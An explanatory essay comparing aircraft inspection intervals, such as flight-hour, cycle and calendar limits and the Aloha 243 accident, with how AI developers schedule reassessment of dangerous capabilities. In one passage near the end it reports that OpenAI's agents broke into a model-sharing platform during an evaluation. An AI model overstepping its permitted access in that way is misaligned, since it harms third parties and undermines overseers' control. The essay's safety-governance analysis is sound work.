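# Aircraft inspection intervals as a model for scheduling the reassessment of AI systems

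## What inspection intervals and reassessment schedules are for

An inspection interval is the maximum amount of flying, time, or both that an operator may allow between inspections of an aircraft item. An airliner has many intervals, one for each scheduled task. Companies that develop advanced AI models have started to write schedules with a similar purpose. They commit to retest their models for dangerous abilities after a certain increase in computing power, by a certain date, or once a measure of a model's ability has risen.

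Aircraft inspection intervals and AI reassessment schedules both exist because a safety finding becomes a poorer guide as things change. After a mechanic finds no crack in a wing fitting, the fitting goes on flexing and damp air goes on reaching it, so a year later the clean result is weak evidence of the fitting's condition. Test results for AI models also age, but for a different reason: people can work out how to get more from a model even when its files are unchanged. Constant inspection isn't practical, since a heavy check keeps an aircraft on the ground for weeks, so someone has to decide in advance how old a finding may get before the next check.

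### How an airline gets its schedule

To set these intervals for a large transport aircraft, airlines start from the Maintenance Review Board Report, which lists the minimum scheduled tasks for an aircraft type and the interval for each. The manufacturer, operators and regulators all contribute to the report, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024). The manufacturer knows the design, the operators know how aircraft perform in service, and the regulators know the rules the aircraft will fly under.

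Airlines for America, the US airlines' trade association, publishes *MSG-3* (2022), a decision-logic process for working out a new aircraft's first scheduled maintenance. MSG stands for Maintenance Steering Group. Every major manufacturer of transport aircraft uses the process, according to *International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB)*, a page from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA.

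Analysts work from the top down, starting with something the aircraft has to do, then asking how it could stop doing it and what would follow. SKYbrary's *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)* (2025), an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, explains that the consequences fall into two basic classes, safety and economic. The analysts also have to determine whether the crew would notice the failure. The IMRBPB's *International MRB/MTB Process Standard (IMPS)* (2022), guidance that eleven aviation authorities maintain through a joint policy board, counts a failure as evident only if it becomes apparent before the next day of flying, normally within 24 hours. A failure that takes longer to become apparent is hidden. For example, if a backup pump seizes, nobody on board has any reason to know as long as the main pump runs. If the loss of both pumps would endanger the aircraft, the analysts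 need a task that finds the failed backup while the main pump is still working.

The manufacturer first writes a handbook of procedures and lists the items that matter enough to analyse. Specialist working groups then apply the MSG-3 logic to those items and propose tasks and intervals. An operator's representative normally chairs each group, the IMRBPB recommends that at least three operators support every meeting, and regulators attend as advisers. An Industry Steering Committee, also normally chaired by an operator, accepts the groups' conclusions or returns them with reasons. The manufacturer then turns the accepted results into a proposed report and submits it at least 90 days before the expected approval date.

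The Maintenance Review Board, which has no industry members, is responsible for approval. In the United States, according to the FAA, the board formally consists only of FAA staff. The manufacturer owns the report, the steering committee accepts it and the regulator approves it. The FAA requires approval no later than the first delivery, so the first intervals for a new type are set before any airline has put it into service. They have to be based on analysis, testing and experience with similar parts. According to SKYbrary, these intervals may be conservative at first, and operators and manufacturers can seek longer ones as experience builds up.

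The approved report is a baseline from which each airline develops its own maintenance programme. The airline uses the report and the manufacturer's maintenance planning document, fits the tasks to its fleet and flying, and submits the result to its national authority, whose approval covers that airline alone. Airlines have a good deal of freedom in how they package the work, but they may not drop the tasks that guard against failures with safety consequences.

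The MSG-3 method and the process standard also have a revision cycle, which EASA gives as three years. According to meeting minutes from EASA (2025), an agency official said that new revisions of both were due that year.

### Letter checks, hours, cycles and dates

The trade magazine Aircraft Commerce (2017) counted 3,424 tasks in the June 2016 revision of the planning document for the Airbus A320 family. Only about 500 applied to the whole family. Whether the rest applied depended on an aircraft's age, weight, engine and modifications. Airlines don't want to open up an aircraft separately for each task, so planners group tasks with similar intervals into packages, which engineers refer to by letter.

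An A check is a light package of work that mechanics usually do overnight. In 2017, the A320 was due for one after 750 flight hours, 750 flight cycles or four months, whichever came first. A typical operator did three or four a year, and a price estimator at the maintenance company Dublin Aerospace put the average one at 150 hours of labour. A C check is more thorough, and the A320's was due at 7,500 flight hours, 5,000 flight cycles or 24 months. In *How to approach aircraft heavy maintenance*, Boeing says a C check usually takes one to two weeks. Boeing also describes a D check, done roughly every 6 to 12 years, that takes an aircraft out of service for weeks or months. During that time, according to Popular Science's *Getting on a plane?*, mechanics take apart most of the components, from the engines to the landing gear and the cabin interior.

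The letter names for maintenance checks are mostly informal. Airbus now rarely uses them in its planning documents, and some airlines have split up the packages of tasks. JetBlue divided the 750-hour work on its A320s into 32 segments so that its route planners could use the long blocks of time the aircraft had spent on the ground. An airline must still do each task within its interval, however it groups them.

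Those intervals are measured in units that match how a part deteriorates, and SKYbrary's *Aircraft Maintenance* gives example parts for each. A flight hour is one hour of an aircraft's operation, and it suits parts that run constantly, such as a fuel pump. A flight cycle is one take-off and landing. Landing gear wears by the cycle because it takes the shock of touching down once per flight, however long the flight. A calendar limit is a date by which work is due, however much the aircraft has flown. Fire extinguishers have calendar limits because they age even in a parked aircraft.

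The unit determines when work is due, and the type of task determines what the mechanic does then. Under a hard-time rule, the mechanic overhauls or replaces the part at a set age, regardless of its condition. An on-condition task is a scheduled check of an item against a standard, and the item stays in service if it passes. For example, a mechanic checks how much of a brake's wear pin still sticks out and leaves the brake on the aircraft if enough does. The check happens on a schedule and only its outcome depends on the part's condition, although the name sounds as if the condition prompts the check. In condition monitoring, continuous or frequent measurements determine when work is due. Engines are the usual example.

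### From overhaul ages to inspection

In the first decades of commercial flying, before airlines relied on inspection, engineers mostly assumed that every part had a right age for overhaul, and that taking it apart at that age would prevent later failures. Mechanics stripped and rebuilt engines and accessories at fixed ages, including many that had nothing wrong with them.

By the 1960s the airlines had enough failure records to test the assumption, and they found little support for it. The first Maintenance Steering Group (MSG) document appeared in 1968, for the Boeing 747. A second followed for the Lockheed L-1011 and the Douglas DC-10, and MSG-3 came out in 1980. The best-known statement of the evidence is *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report by two United Airlines maintenance specialists that the US Department of Defense sponsored as a guide for military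 equipment. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* describes how the chance of failure changed with age across United's components. For each kind of item, Nowlan and Heap estimated how likely those that had survived to a given age were to fail in the next stretch of use. When they plotted these probabilities against age, the curves fell into six shapes.

| Pattern | Chance of failure as the item ages | Share of items |
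| --- | --- | --- |
| A | High when new, then level, then a marked rise (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
| B | Level or slowly rising, then a marked rise | 2% |
| C | Slow, steady rise with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a level rate | 7% |
| E | Level throughout | 14% |
| F | High when new, then a drop to a level rate | 68% |

Only the items in patterns A and B, 6% of the total, had a distinct age at which they wore out. An age limit might also help the items in pattern C, which brings the share to 11%. A fixed overhaul age had little benefit for the other 89%. If a part is no more likely to fail at 5,000 hours than at 500, replacing it does not reduce the risk of failure. Replacing a pattern F part increases that risk, because these parts are most likely to fail when new.

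These figures are shares of items in one airline's fleet. They are not weighted by danger, so they do not show that wear-out is a minor hazard. Simple parts and parts under repeated load, such as tyres and metal structure, do wear out, and some of them are the parts whose failure would be worst. Nowlan and Heap kept age limits for such cases. Two of the four basic tasks in their scheme are age limits, which require reworking or discarding an item before it reaches a maximum age. The other two are inspections, one for signs of an approaching failure and one for failures that the crew has not noticed.

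The effect on schedules was still large. According to Nowlan and Heap, the original programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled 339 items for overhaul, while the programme for the later DC-10 scheduled seven. MSG-3 also reflects this lesson. Its principles, as SKYbrary summarises them, include that few complex items show wear-out and that needless tasks can introduce human error, so an interval can be too short as well as too long.

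### Why an AI model that passed may need another test

AI developers came to scheduled testing through safety policies, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and then others published from 2023 onwards. In these policies, each company stated in advance when it would be too dangerous to continue developing a model, or to release it, without further protection. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. One common example is the ability to give a person with little training serious help towards a biological weapon.

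To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give serious help towards severe harm or cause it by itself. Evaluators may ask the model expert-level questions, have it try to break into a simulated computer network, or compare how people do on a task with and without its help. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, reviewed the companies' policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight shared components, including full elicitation of a model's capabilities and the timing and frequency of evaluations.

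Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a trained model, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower task) or more computation per answer. It matters because a low score may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the evaluators did not find the way to make it succeed. Similarly, a mechanic who inspects an aircraft with a dim torch may find no defects because there are none or because the light was too weak to show them.

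Developers also need a way to say how far apart two models are before anyone has tested the newer one. The amount of computation that went into training is a natural candidate, but the raw count misleads when methods improve, since a better algorithm reaches the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that models trained by different methods can be compared. In its simplest form:

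effective compute = training operations × efficiency gain over a reference method

Suppose a developer trains a new model using three times as many operations as the last one and a method that is twice as efficient. The new model's effective compute is then six times the old model's. The developer can easily count the operations but has to estimate the efficiency gain.

A passing evaluation result can go out of date in several ways. The developer may train a successor with more effective compute, so that the old result describes a different model, or it may keep fine-tuning the model it tested. Users may connect an unchanged model to new tools or let it compute for longer on each answer. Better elicitation may also reveal an ability that the model already had but the first test missed. Reassessment means repeating the evaluations, or the risk analysis based on them, for any of these reasons.

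*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' policies on, among other things, how well they allow for gains that arrive after training. Microsoft's framework scored 50% on this. It commits the company to checking at least every six months for progress in fine-tuning and tools, with deeper testing for any model that shows frontier capabilities. The reviewers wanted more about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and can often do more when they use more computation on each answer. This kind of ageing is hard to schedule for because the model's files don't change when it happens. The framework scored zero for having third parties vet its evaluation methods, which is roughly what regulators do on a Maintenance Review Board.

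### The three pairings

A full reassessment resembles an on-condition task because evaluators compare the model with a standard, and it stays in service if it passes. Aviation uses three kinds of trigger to decide when a test is due, and each has a rough AI counterpart. Published comparisons of the two fields mostly concern certification and auditing, so the pairing of triggers here is an inference from each field's descriptions of its own schedules.

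Flight hours and flight cycles measure the exposure that wears an aircraft part. The counterpart for AI systems is effective compute, which measures what has gone into training. Either count can trigger a test before anyone has examined the part or the model. This is convenient, but it is safe only to the extent that the count rises with the danger.

A calendar limit requires an aircraft to be inspected by a set date even if it has not flown, because a parked aircraft still corrodes. A calendar limit for an AI system would likewise require reassessment by a set date even if the developer has trained nothing new, because tools and prompting methods improve while the model stays the same.

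Condition monitoring in aviation corresponds to the capability indicator in AI, a measurement such as a benchmark score that a developer can take often and with little effort to decide whether a full reassessment is due. Airlines monitor engine readings to catch faults while there is still time to act. Benchmark scores can give developers a similar warning of a dangerous ability only if the scores change before the ability arrives.

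## Limits set by use, in flight hours, flight cycles and compute

How well a use limit works depends on how closely the unit it counts tracks damage. If damage builds up faster than flight hours or flights add up, an aircraft can be well within its limit and still be close to failure, and counting more carefully won't help.

### Why a fuselage ages by the flight

The air at cruising altitude is too thin for passengers to breathe comfortably, so airliners pressurize their cabins. The pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air stretches the fuselage skin as the aircraft climbs, and the skin relaxes as it descends. After many repetitions the metal can fatigue, meaning that cracks start and grow even though no single load is strong enough to break it. A crack usually starts where stress concentrates, such as the edge of a rivet hole, and each further load can lengthen it slightly.

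The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a case study of an accident in Hawaii, explains that flight cycles matter much more than flight hours for cracking in a pressurised fuselage. Each flight stretches the skin about once, whether it lasts 20 minutes or eight hours. Once the cabin is at pressure, the load on the skin stays roughly steady, so another hour of cruising adds little fatigue.

Flight hours and flight cycles can give very different measures of the same aircraft's use. Boeing's 737NG airliners flew an average of 2,593 hours a year in 2016, according to Aircraft Commerce. For several flight lengths, the table shows how many cycles an aircraft would complete in a year at that rate and in 20,000 hours, the interval Boeing once recommended for the heaviest check on the 737. The cycle counts come from dividing hours by flight length, and the last row represents a larger, long-haul aircraft.

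| Average flight | Cycles in a year of 2,593 hours | Cycles in 20,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 7,779 | 60,000 |
| 40 minutes | 3,890 | 30,000 |
| 2 hours | 1,297 | 10,000 |
| 8 hours | 324 | 2,500 |

After the same number of hours, the aircraft on 40-minute flights has stretched its skin 12 times as often as the one on eight-hour flights. An interval in hours that suited the long-haul fuselage would be far too long for the short-haul one. Counting only cycles would ignore how long a part runs on each flight. If a fuel pump that runs throughout the flight were checked every 5,000 cycles, the long-haul aircraft's pump would run for 40,000 hours between checks and the short-haul aircraft's for about 3,300.

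Maintenance programmes therefore set limits in both flight hours and flight cycles. The Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation Safety Inspector Guide* (2023) includes a sample programme with a structural inspection every 5,000 flights until the aircraft reaches 20,000, and every 3,000 flights after that. The shorter interval makes sense if an older structure is more likely to have cracks already. Other structural inspections in the sample have limits in hours and months.

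Hawaiian Airlines uses Boeing 717s for about 170 flights a day between islands, most of them lasting 30 to 50 minutes. The FAA has ordered repeated inspections for cracks in the 717's upper lock link assembly, and AirInsight, an aviation news site, attributes the order to the number of cycles these aircraft fly.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

Aloha Airlines, a Hawaiian operator, scheduled its heavy structural inspections by flight hours even though its flights were unusually short. On 28 April 1988, its flight 243, a Boeing 737-200 carrying 95 people from Hilo to Honolulu, lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard and seriously injured eight other people, and the pilots made an emergency landing on Maui. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989) gives the probable cause as the failure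 of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect serious disbonding (the separation of glued panels) and fatigue damage.

The aircraft had flown 35,496 hours and 89,680 cycles, which works out at about 24 minutes a flight. Aloha did the heaviest inspection, the D check, every 15,000 hours. That looked cautious beside Boeing's recommended 20,000. But in a letter to the airline, the NTSB (1989) pointed out that Boeing had assumed about 1.5 cycles per flight hour, while Aloha's fleet was flying about three. Converting both intervals into cycles reverses the comparison:

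Boeing's recommendation: 20,000 hours × 1.5 = 30,000 cycles

Aloha's programme: 15,000 hours × 3 = 45,000 cycles

Aloha was therefore allowing one and a half times as many cycles between inspections, the same ratio the NTSB gave. The airline would have needed an inspection every 10,000 hours to stay within 30,000 cycles. The FAA had approved the 15,000-hour interval.

A cycle is also an approximate unit. On a very short flight the aircraft may not climb high enough to need full cabin pressure, so the skin stretches less. The NTSB found that, even with an adjustment for partial pressurisation, Aloha's aircraft were building up cycles faster than other 737s and faster than Boeing had assumed.

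The damage also depended on how Boeing built the joint. On early 737s, Boeing overlapped neighbouring skin panels by about three inches and joined them with adhesive and three rows of rivets. It intended the adhesive to carry the pressure load. According to the FAA, the adhesive cured at room temperature, so workers had to keep it as cold as dry ice until shortly before use. Condensation, poor surface preparation and early curing all weakened the bond, and some areas never bonded. Moisture then got into the gaps and caused corrosion, which led to more disbonding.

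Where the adhesive had failed, the rivets carried the load. The recesses for the rivet heads went through the full thickness of the upper skin and left a sharp edge where stress concentrated. Small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes and then joined up quickly. Engineers had expected reinforcing straps to stop a long crack, so that a flap of skin would open and release the air safely. Because of that assumption, the special inspection programme for older designs left out this part of the fuselage.

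Each flight cycle did much more damage to a joint whose adhesive had failed than to a sound one, and corrosion could weaken the adhesive while the aircraft was parked. A limit in cycles would have brought Aloha's inspections forward, but it would not have accounted for the corrosion. The NTSB criticised the airline on both counts. It thought the eight years Aloha took to complete a D check was too long to catch corrosion early. It recommended a maximum number of cycles for operators with short flights and a calendar limit for those that fly few hours.

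Aloha also split the D check into 52 work packages, and mechanics did much of the work overnight before the aircraft flew again in the morning. In the NTSB's view, this kept anyone from assessing the condition of the whole aircraft. An airline can therefore complete every task on time and still miss damage that is obvious only when someone looks at the whole structure.

### Keeping the count

Airlines log the take-off and landing of each flight, which gives them both hours and cycles. If the log misses flights, every interval based on it becomes longer than the airline intended. If it misses one flight in ten, for instance, an inspection due at 5,000 flights will happen after about 5,556. A log that counts too many flights brings the inspection forward, which costs money but is safer. A small error hardly matters. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Aloha Jetliner’s Damage Greater Than Suspected*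 reported an early count of 89,672 flights for the Aloha aircraft, eight below the final figure.

A meter can also work accurately but measure the wrong thing. Many light aircraft have a timer that counts engine revolutions and converts them into hours at a reference speed. If the reference is 2,400 revolutions per minute and the pilot cruises at 2,000, the timer advances by only 50 minutes for each hour in the air. An owner who relied on it for a 100-hour inspection would do the inspection after 120 hours of cruising. Revolutions may be the better unit for engine wear, but the timer undercounts use for anything that wears with time in the air.

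The NTSB took the figure of three cycles per hour from Aloha's own flight records, but the inspection interval was not based on it. Aloha's records of inspection work were less reliable. In November 1987, Aloha inspected a different joint on the same aircraft to comply with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order from an aviation authority. Mechanics found some cracks by eye and made two repairs. Staff later said that they had also tested the remaining rivets in the panel with eddy currents, a method that finds cracks by inducing small electric currents in the metal. This test does not appear in the maintenance records.

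After the accident, investigators counted the marks that each load had left on the crack surfaces to estimate how long the cracks had been at the inspection. Five of the largest cracks in that joint had grown by less than 0.020 inches over the 2,624 cycles since then, so they must have been about 0.09 to 0.13 inches long in November. Aloha's inspectors could reliably find cracks longer than 0.08 inches with their equipment. The NTSB concluded that the inspectors had either not done the test or done it badly.

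Setting the inspection interval in a better unit might not have prevented the Aloha accident on its own. It would have made the inspection happen sooner but would not have improved it. Aloha's inspection missed cracks that were large enough to find, and the directive did not cover the joint that failed, although a Boeing bulletin had recommended inspecting it.

### Training a model and running it

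The literal AI counterpart of a flight hour is an hour of running a deployed model. Developers have instead based their use limits on the effective compute that goes into training a model. The two quantities affect danger differently.

Running a model does not wear it out. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and answering questions does not change those weights. Even after a billion questions, evaluators who repeated the original test in the same way should get about the same result.

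Heavier use does raise the exposure to harm. Suppose that each request has a small, independent chance *p* of leading to serious harm. The chance of at least one such event in *N* requests is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the probability *p* that a single request causes serious harm is one in 100 million, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 1% over a million requests and about 63% over 100 million. The real risk is harder to calculate because people who want to misuse a model try repeatedly and share what works. Fleet size is a closer aviation comparison for this kind of exposure. An airline with twice as many aircraft should expect twice as many accidents at the same accident rate, even if no aircraft is more worn.

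Volume also affects how large a safety test needs to be. If evaluators try to get past a model's safeguards 3,000 times and never succeed, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below one in 1,000. That may be good enough for a small trial. If users make a million such attempts a day, the same result is compatible with almost 1,000 successes a day. Growth in use is therefore a reason to run a larger test or monitor more closely, and repeating the old test would add little. Growth also affects capability results indirectly, because with more users, someone is more likely to discover an elicitation method that the evaluators missed.

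OpenAI takes account of exposure without counting requests. Its main policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for safeguards against a model causing harm on its own before large-scale internal use of any model with a "High" level of cybersecurity ability. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written to meet new AI laws, OpenAI may reassess a model if the way people use it materially increases risk. In both cases, the company has to judge when the scale or type of use has changed enough to call for safeguards or a new assessment.

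### How developers estimate effective compute

Training compute is closer to a measure of how much a model has changed from the last one. The efficiency gain is the hard part of effective compute to determine because it can't be measured directly. The developer has to infer it by estimating how much computation the old method would have needed to produce a model as good as the new one.

One approach uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that relate computation to a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. A common form is:

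*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation, and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computation would remove. To find the constants *a* and *b*, researchers train a series of small models with the old method and fit the curve to the data. They then measure the new model's loss and solve for the computation the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that figure by the computation used to train the new model gives the efficiency gain.

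Because the exponent *b* is small, loss falls slowly as compute rises, and a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimate of effective compute. A 3.5% error in the removable part of the loss (*L* − *E*) changes the estimate by a factor of two if *b* is 0.05, and by about 26% if *b* is 0.15. Researchers are also uncertain about the value of *E* and about whether a gain measured on small models will hold for a model thousands of times larger.

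The other approach estimates effective compute from benchmark scores. Suppose that models trained with the old method score 40%, 50% and 60% on a test after 1, 4 and 16 units of computation, and a new model scores 60% after 4 units. The new model's effective compute is 16 units, so the new method is four times as efficient. On this scale, an error of five percentage points in the score changes the estimate by a factor of two. This approach stops working when models approach a perfect score, because a much better model can gain only a point or two.

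A model's effective compute also depends on the benchmark used to estimate it. A new method might look three times as efficient on factual questions and ten times as efficient on programming, so there would be no single correct figure. A developer worried about cyberattacks would want the programming figure rather than one based on loss, which averages over all the text, most of it unrelated to cyberattacks.

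Adjusting flight cycles for partial pressurisation is similar, since it also weights a raw count by the effect of each unit. In Aloha's case the adjustment was too small to change the conclusion, but with effective compute the uncertainty in the adjustment can be as large as the increase meant to trigger a test.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer answers

Effective compute works best as a unit when each new model is a larger version of the last, trained in much the same way. Several newer methods improve models in other ways.

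Developers have produced reasoning models using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing better models more often as a result. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computation for a model's initial training and another 10 for reinforcement learning. Total computation has risen by only 10%, but the model may have become much better at programming or at planning a long task.

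Effective compute could in principle capture this through a large efficiency gain, but the developer would need a way to measure that gain. Loss is a poor guide, because reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks and does not aim to improve the prediction of text. That leaves benchmarks, so the developer has to test the model's abilities before it can calculate whether such a test is due. A compute trigger was attractive mainly because it could work before anyone had examined the model. It loses that advantage when the efficiency gain has to come from benchmark scores, and becomes a capability indicator expressed in units of compute.

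It is also unclear which training to count. Evaluators often fine-tune a model to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), written when the company tested models after each fourfold increase in compute since the last one tested, says there is no clear line between trying very hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it. A short round of fine-tuning may therefore count either as part of the test or as the creation of a new model.

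Distillation causes a different accounting problem. The developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher took 1,000 units of computation and the student took 20, the student's own count is 2% of the teacher's, although the student may have much of the teacher's ability. Adding the teacher's computation gives 1,020 units, which overstates what the student can do if it learned only a narrow skill. This problem is simpler for aircraft parts. When a mechanic fits a used part to another aircraft, the part's earlier hours and cycles carry over, and they still describe the same part.

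OpenAI's 2025 framework compares distilled models with their source models. It covers a distilled model if its capability has increased significantly and unexpectedly. If the source model was below the "High" threshold, the distilled version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its capability has risen significantly. This shortcut is sensible, but it depends on the source model's result still being valid.

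A limit based on training compute does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A user may let the same model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best one, without bringing it any closer to the limit. Computation per answer also differs from deployment volume. If 10,000 people each ask an easy question, exposure rises but the model can't solve harder problems than before, whereas one person who uses 10,000 times as much computation on a single hard problem may get a solution that was out of reach in the original test.

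OpenAI responds by testing models at their highest-capability settings and with the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how far above the lower bound a determined user could get with a larger budget.

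### OpenAI's twofold trigger

OpenAI once had an explicit compute trigger for reassessment. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training. These included a test whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The doubling was the measurable condition, and the breakthrough condition partly covered cases in which the estimate of effective compute lagged behind the model's real ability, although OpenAI did not define a major breakthrough.

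The same document describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's safety staff discover a much better prompting technique. They use it to update their forecasts, find that a model still in training will reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity within six months, and ask for an urgent review. A doubling rule alone would not have prompted that review, since better prompting adds no training compute.

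The April 2025 version does not use a compute multiple to decide what to test. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards report does not address. This includes every frontier model that the company plans to release externally, as well as agents that substantially advance what its systems can do, including some that only OpenAI staff use. A significant change in how an existing model is available, such as allowing users to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, can also require a new assessment. When forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company chooses a point during development to test it.

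The new rules handle reinforcement learning and distillation better than a doubling of compute did, because they refer to capability directly, but they are harder for an outsider to check. An auditor with the training logs and an agreed way of estimating efficiency could work out whether compute had doubled, but "plausible chance" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. Aloha's interval used the wrong unit, but because it was a number, investigators could convert it into cycles and show how far it exceeded Boeing's assumption.

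Compute still helps determine which models the law covers. OpenAI's companion policy from May 2026 depends on legal compute thresholds. Under that policy, OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. OpenAI contrasts the policy with its Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds. OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

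In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 2026. In the breach, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It based the decision on Astra's ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

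## Calendar limits and the changes that happen without use

When an airline parks an aircraft, its flight hours and flight cycles stop accumulating, but the aircraft still deteriorates, and some of the damage comes from not flying.

### What ages in a parked aircraft

Corrosion is the main concern. Metal reacts with moisture and oxygen, and salt speeds up the reaction. Water collects in the lower fuselage, under galleys and lavatories, and in the narrow gaps between overlapping panels. It can stay there for weeks if nobody opens the aircraft up.

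Rubber seals harden, and some dry out when the fluid around them drains away, so they leak once the system is back under pressure. Hydraulic fluid absorbs water. Water also settles at the bottom of fuel tanks, where microbes can grow between the water and the fuel and produce acids that attack the metal. Batteries lose charge, and a lead-acid battery that stays flat for long permanently loses some of its capacity.

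Another reason to set calendar limits for emergency equipment is that crews rarely use it, so ordinary flying doesn't reveal that it has failed. An emergency locator transmitter, for example, is a radio beacon that guides rescuers to a crash. US regulations require owners to replace its battery once half of the battery's useful life has passed, even if the beacon has never sent a signal.

Airlines manage corrosion in the airframe through a corrosion prevention and control programme. Mechanics open up each area of the structure by a set date, clean it, remove any corrosion and renew the protective coating. They grade the corrosion from Level 1 to Level 3. Level 1 corrosion is local, and the mechanic can grind it away without making the metal thinner than the manufacturer allows. Level 2 corrosion requires the part to be repaired, reinforced or replaced. Level 3 corrosion is a potentially urgent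 danger to airworthiness. The airline aims to find nothing worse than Level 1, and repeated Level 2 findings are a sign that it should inspect sooner or protect the metal better.

Most privately owned light aircraft in the United States have a single inspection deadline for everything that ages. The owner may fly the aircraft only if it has passed an annual inspection within the preceding 12 calendar months. Because the rule counts whole months, an inspection on 3 March 2026 is good until 31 March 2027. The deadline is the same whether the aircraft flies 300 hours in that time or none. The owner may leave the aircraft in the hangar after the deadline, but must have it inspected before flying it again.

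### The Boeing 737s parked in 2020

Airlines parked thousands of aircraft in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for travel. On 23 July, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2020) ordered checks of an engine air valve on Boeing 737s from the 737-300 to the 737-900ER. The FAA had received four recent reports of an engine shutting down because this valve had stuck open.

A jet engine's compressor squeezes air in stages, and airliners draw off some of that air, called bleed air, for jobs such as pressurising the cabin. At high power, these 737s take it from the fifth stage. At low power, the fifth stage can't supply enough pressure, so a second valve opens and takes air from a later stage. A one-way check valve then has to close to keep the higher-pressure air from flowing back into the fifth stage.

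Corrosion inside the check valve during storage could make it stick. According to the FAA, the valve might open normally at take-off power and then fail to close when the pilots reduced power to begin the descent. Airflow through the compressor would break down, and the crew would be unable to restart the engine. The aircraft could therefore take off and cruise with no sign of trouble.

A 737 has two engines so that it can keep flying if one fails. This works well against faults that arise separately, but both engines of a parked aircraft have stood in the same damp air for the same number of days. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), sent to foreign regulators the same day, reported that operators had inspected about 200 aircraft and found many corroded valves. On six aircraft, or about 3%, the valves on both engines were corroded. This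 shows that the second engine gave less protection than it would against independent faults, although 3% is not the chance of losing both engines, because a corroded valve doesn't always stick.

The directive defined storage as seven or more consecutive days without a flight. Operators had to inspect the valves on any stored aircraft before it flew again, and on any aircraft that had flown ten or fewer times since returning from storage. Aircraft that had flown 11 or more times since then were exempt, presumably because their valves had opened and closed often enough to reveal a problem. More flying therefore removed the need for an inspection instead of bringing it closer, as it would under a use limit.

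Seven days without flying also differs from a calendar limit because a single flight resets the count. An aircraft that flew once every six days would never have met the definition of storage, although it spent nearly all its time on the ground. Boeing gave a broader warning in a statement in Fox Business' *FAA issues emergency directive on 2,000 Boeing 737 NG, Classic planes*, saying that the valve could be more susceptible to corrosion on aircraft that were in storage or used infrequently.

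The inspection was an ordinary on-condition task. A mechanic turned the valve's flaps by hand at least three times to see whether they moved freely under gravity, and measured the clearance between the bushings they pivot on, which had to be at least 0.004 inches. If the valve passed, the mechanic then checked it for cracks, loose bushings and rubbing. The directive let operators keep a corroded valve if it passed the movement and clearance tests, although Fox Business reported that they had to replace any valve with corrosion.

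The FAA estimated in its final rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), that the inspection would take six hours of labour per aircraft and cost $510, or about $1.1 million for the 2,161 aircraft on the US register. It skipped the usual public consultation because operators had to act before one could finish. The newer 737 MAX did not need the inspection because its valves are a different size and their internal parts are made of a more corrosion-resistant material. The right limit for a parked aircraft therefore depends on its design as well as on how long it has stood.

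### What changes around an unchanged model

An AI model's weights stay the same in storage and in use, but people keep finding ways to get more capability from them.

Some of these ways only require different wording. A prompt that asks a model to plan, check its work and try again may succeed where a plain request failed. Others involve software, such as scaffolds that let a model run code, search the web, keep notes and divide a long job among several copies of itself. A model that could only describe a cyberattack when evaluators tested it might be able to carry out parts of one after someone connects it to hacking tools. Falling prices also let a user buy more attempts or longer reasoning with the same amount of money.

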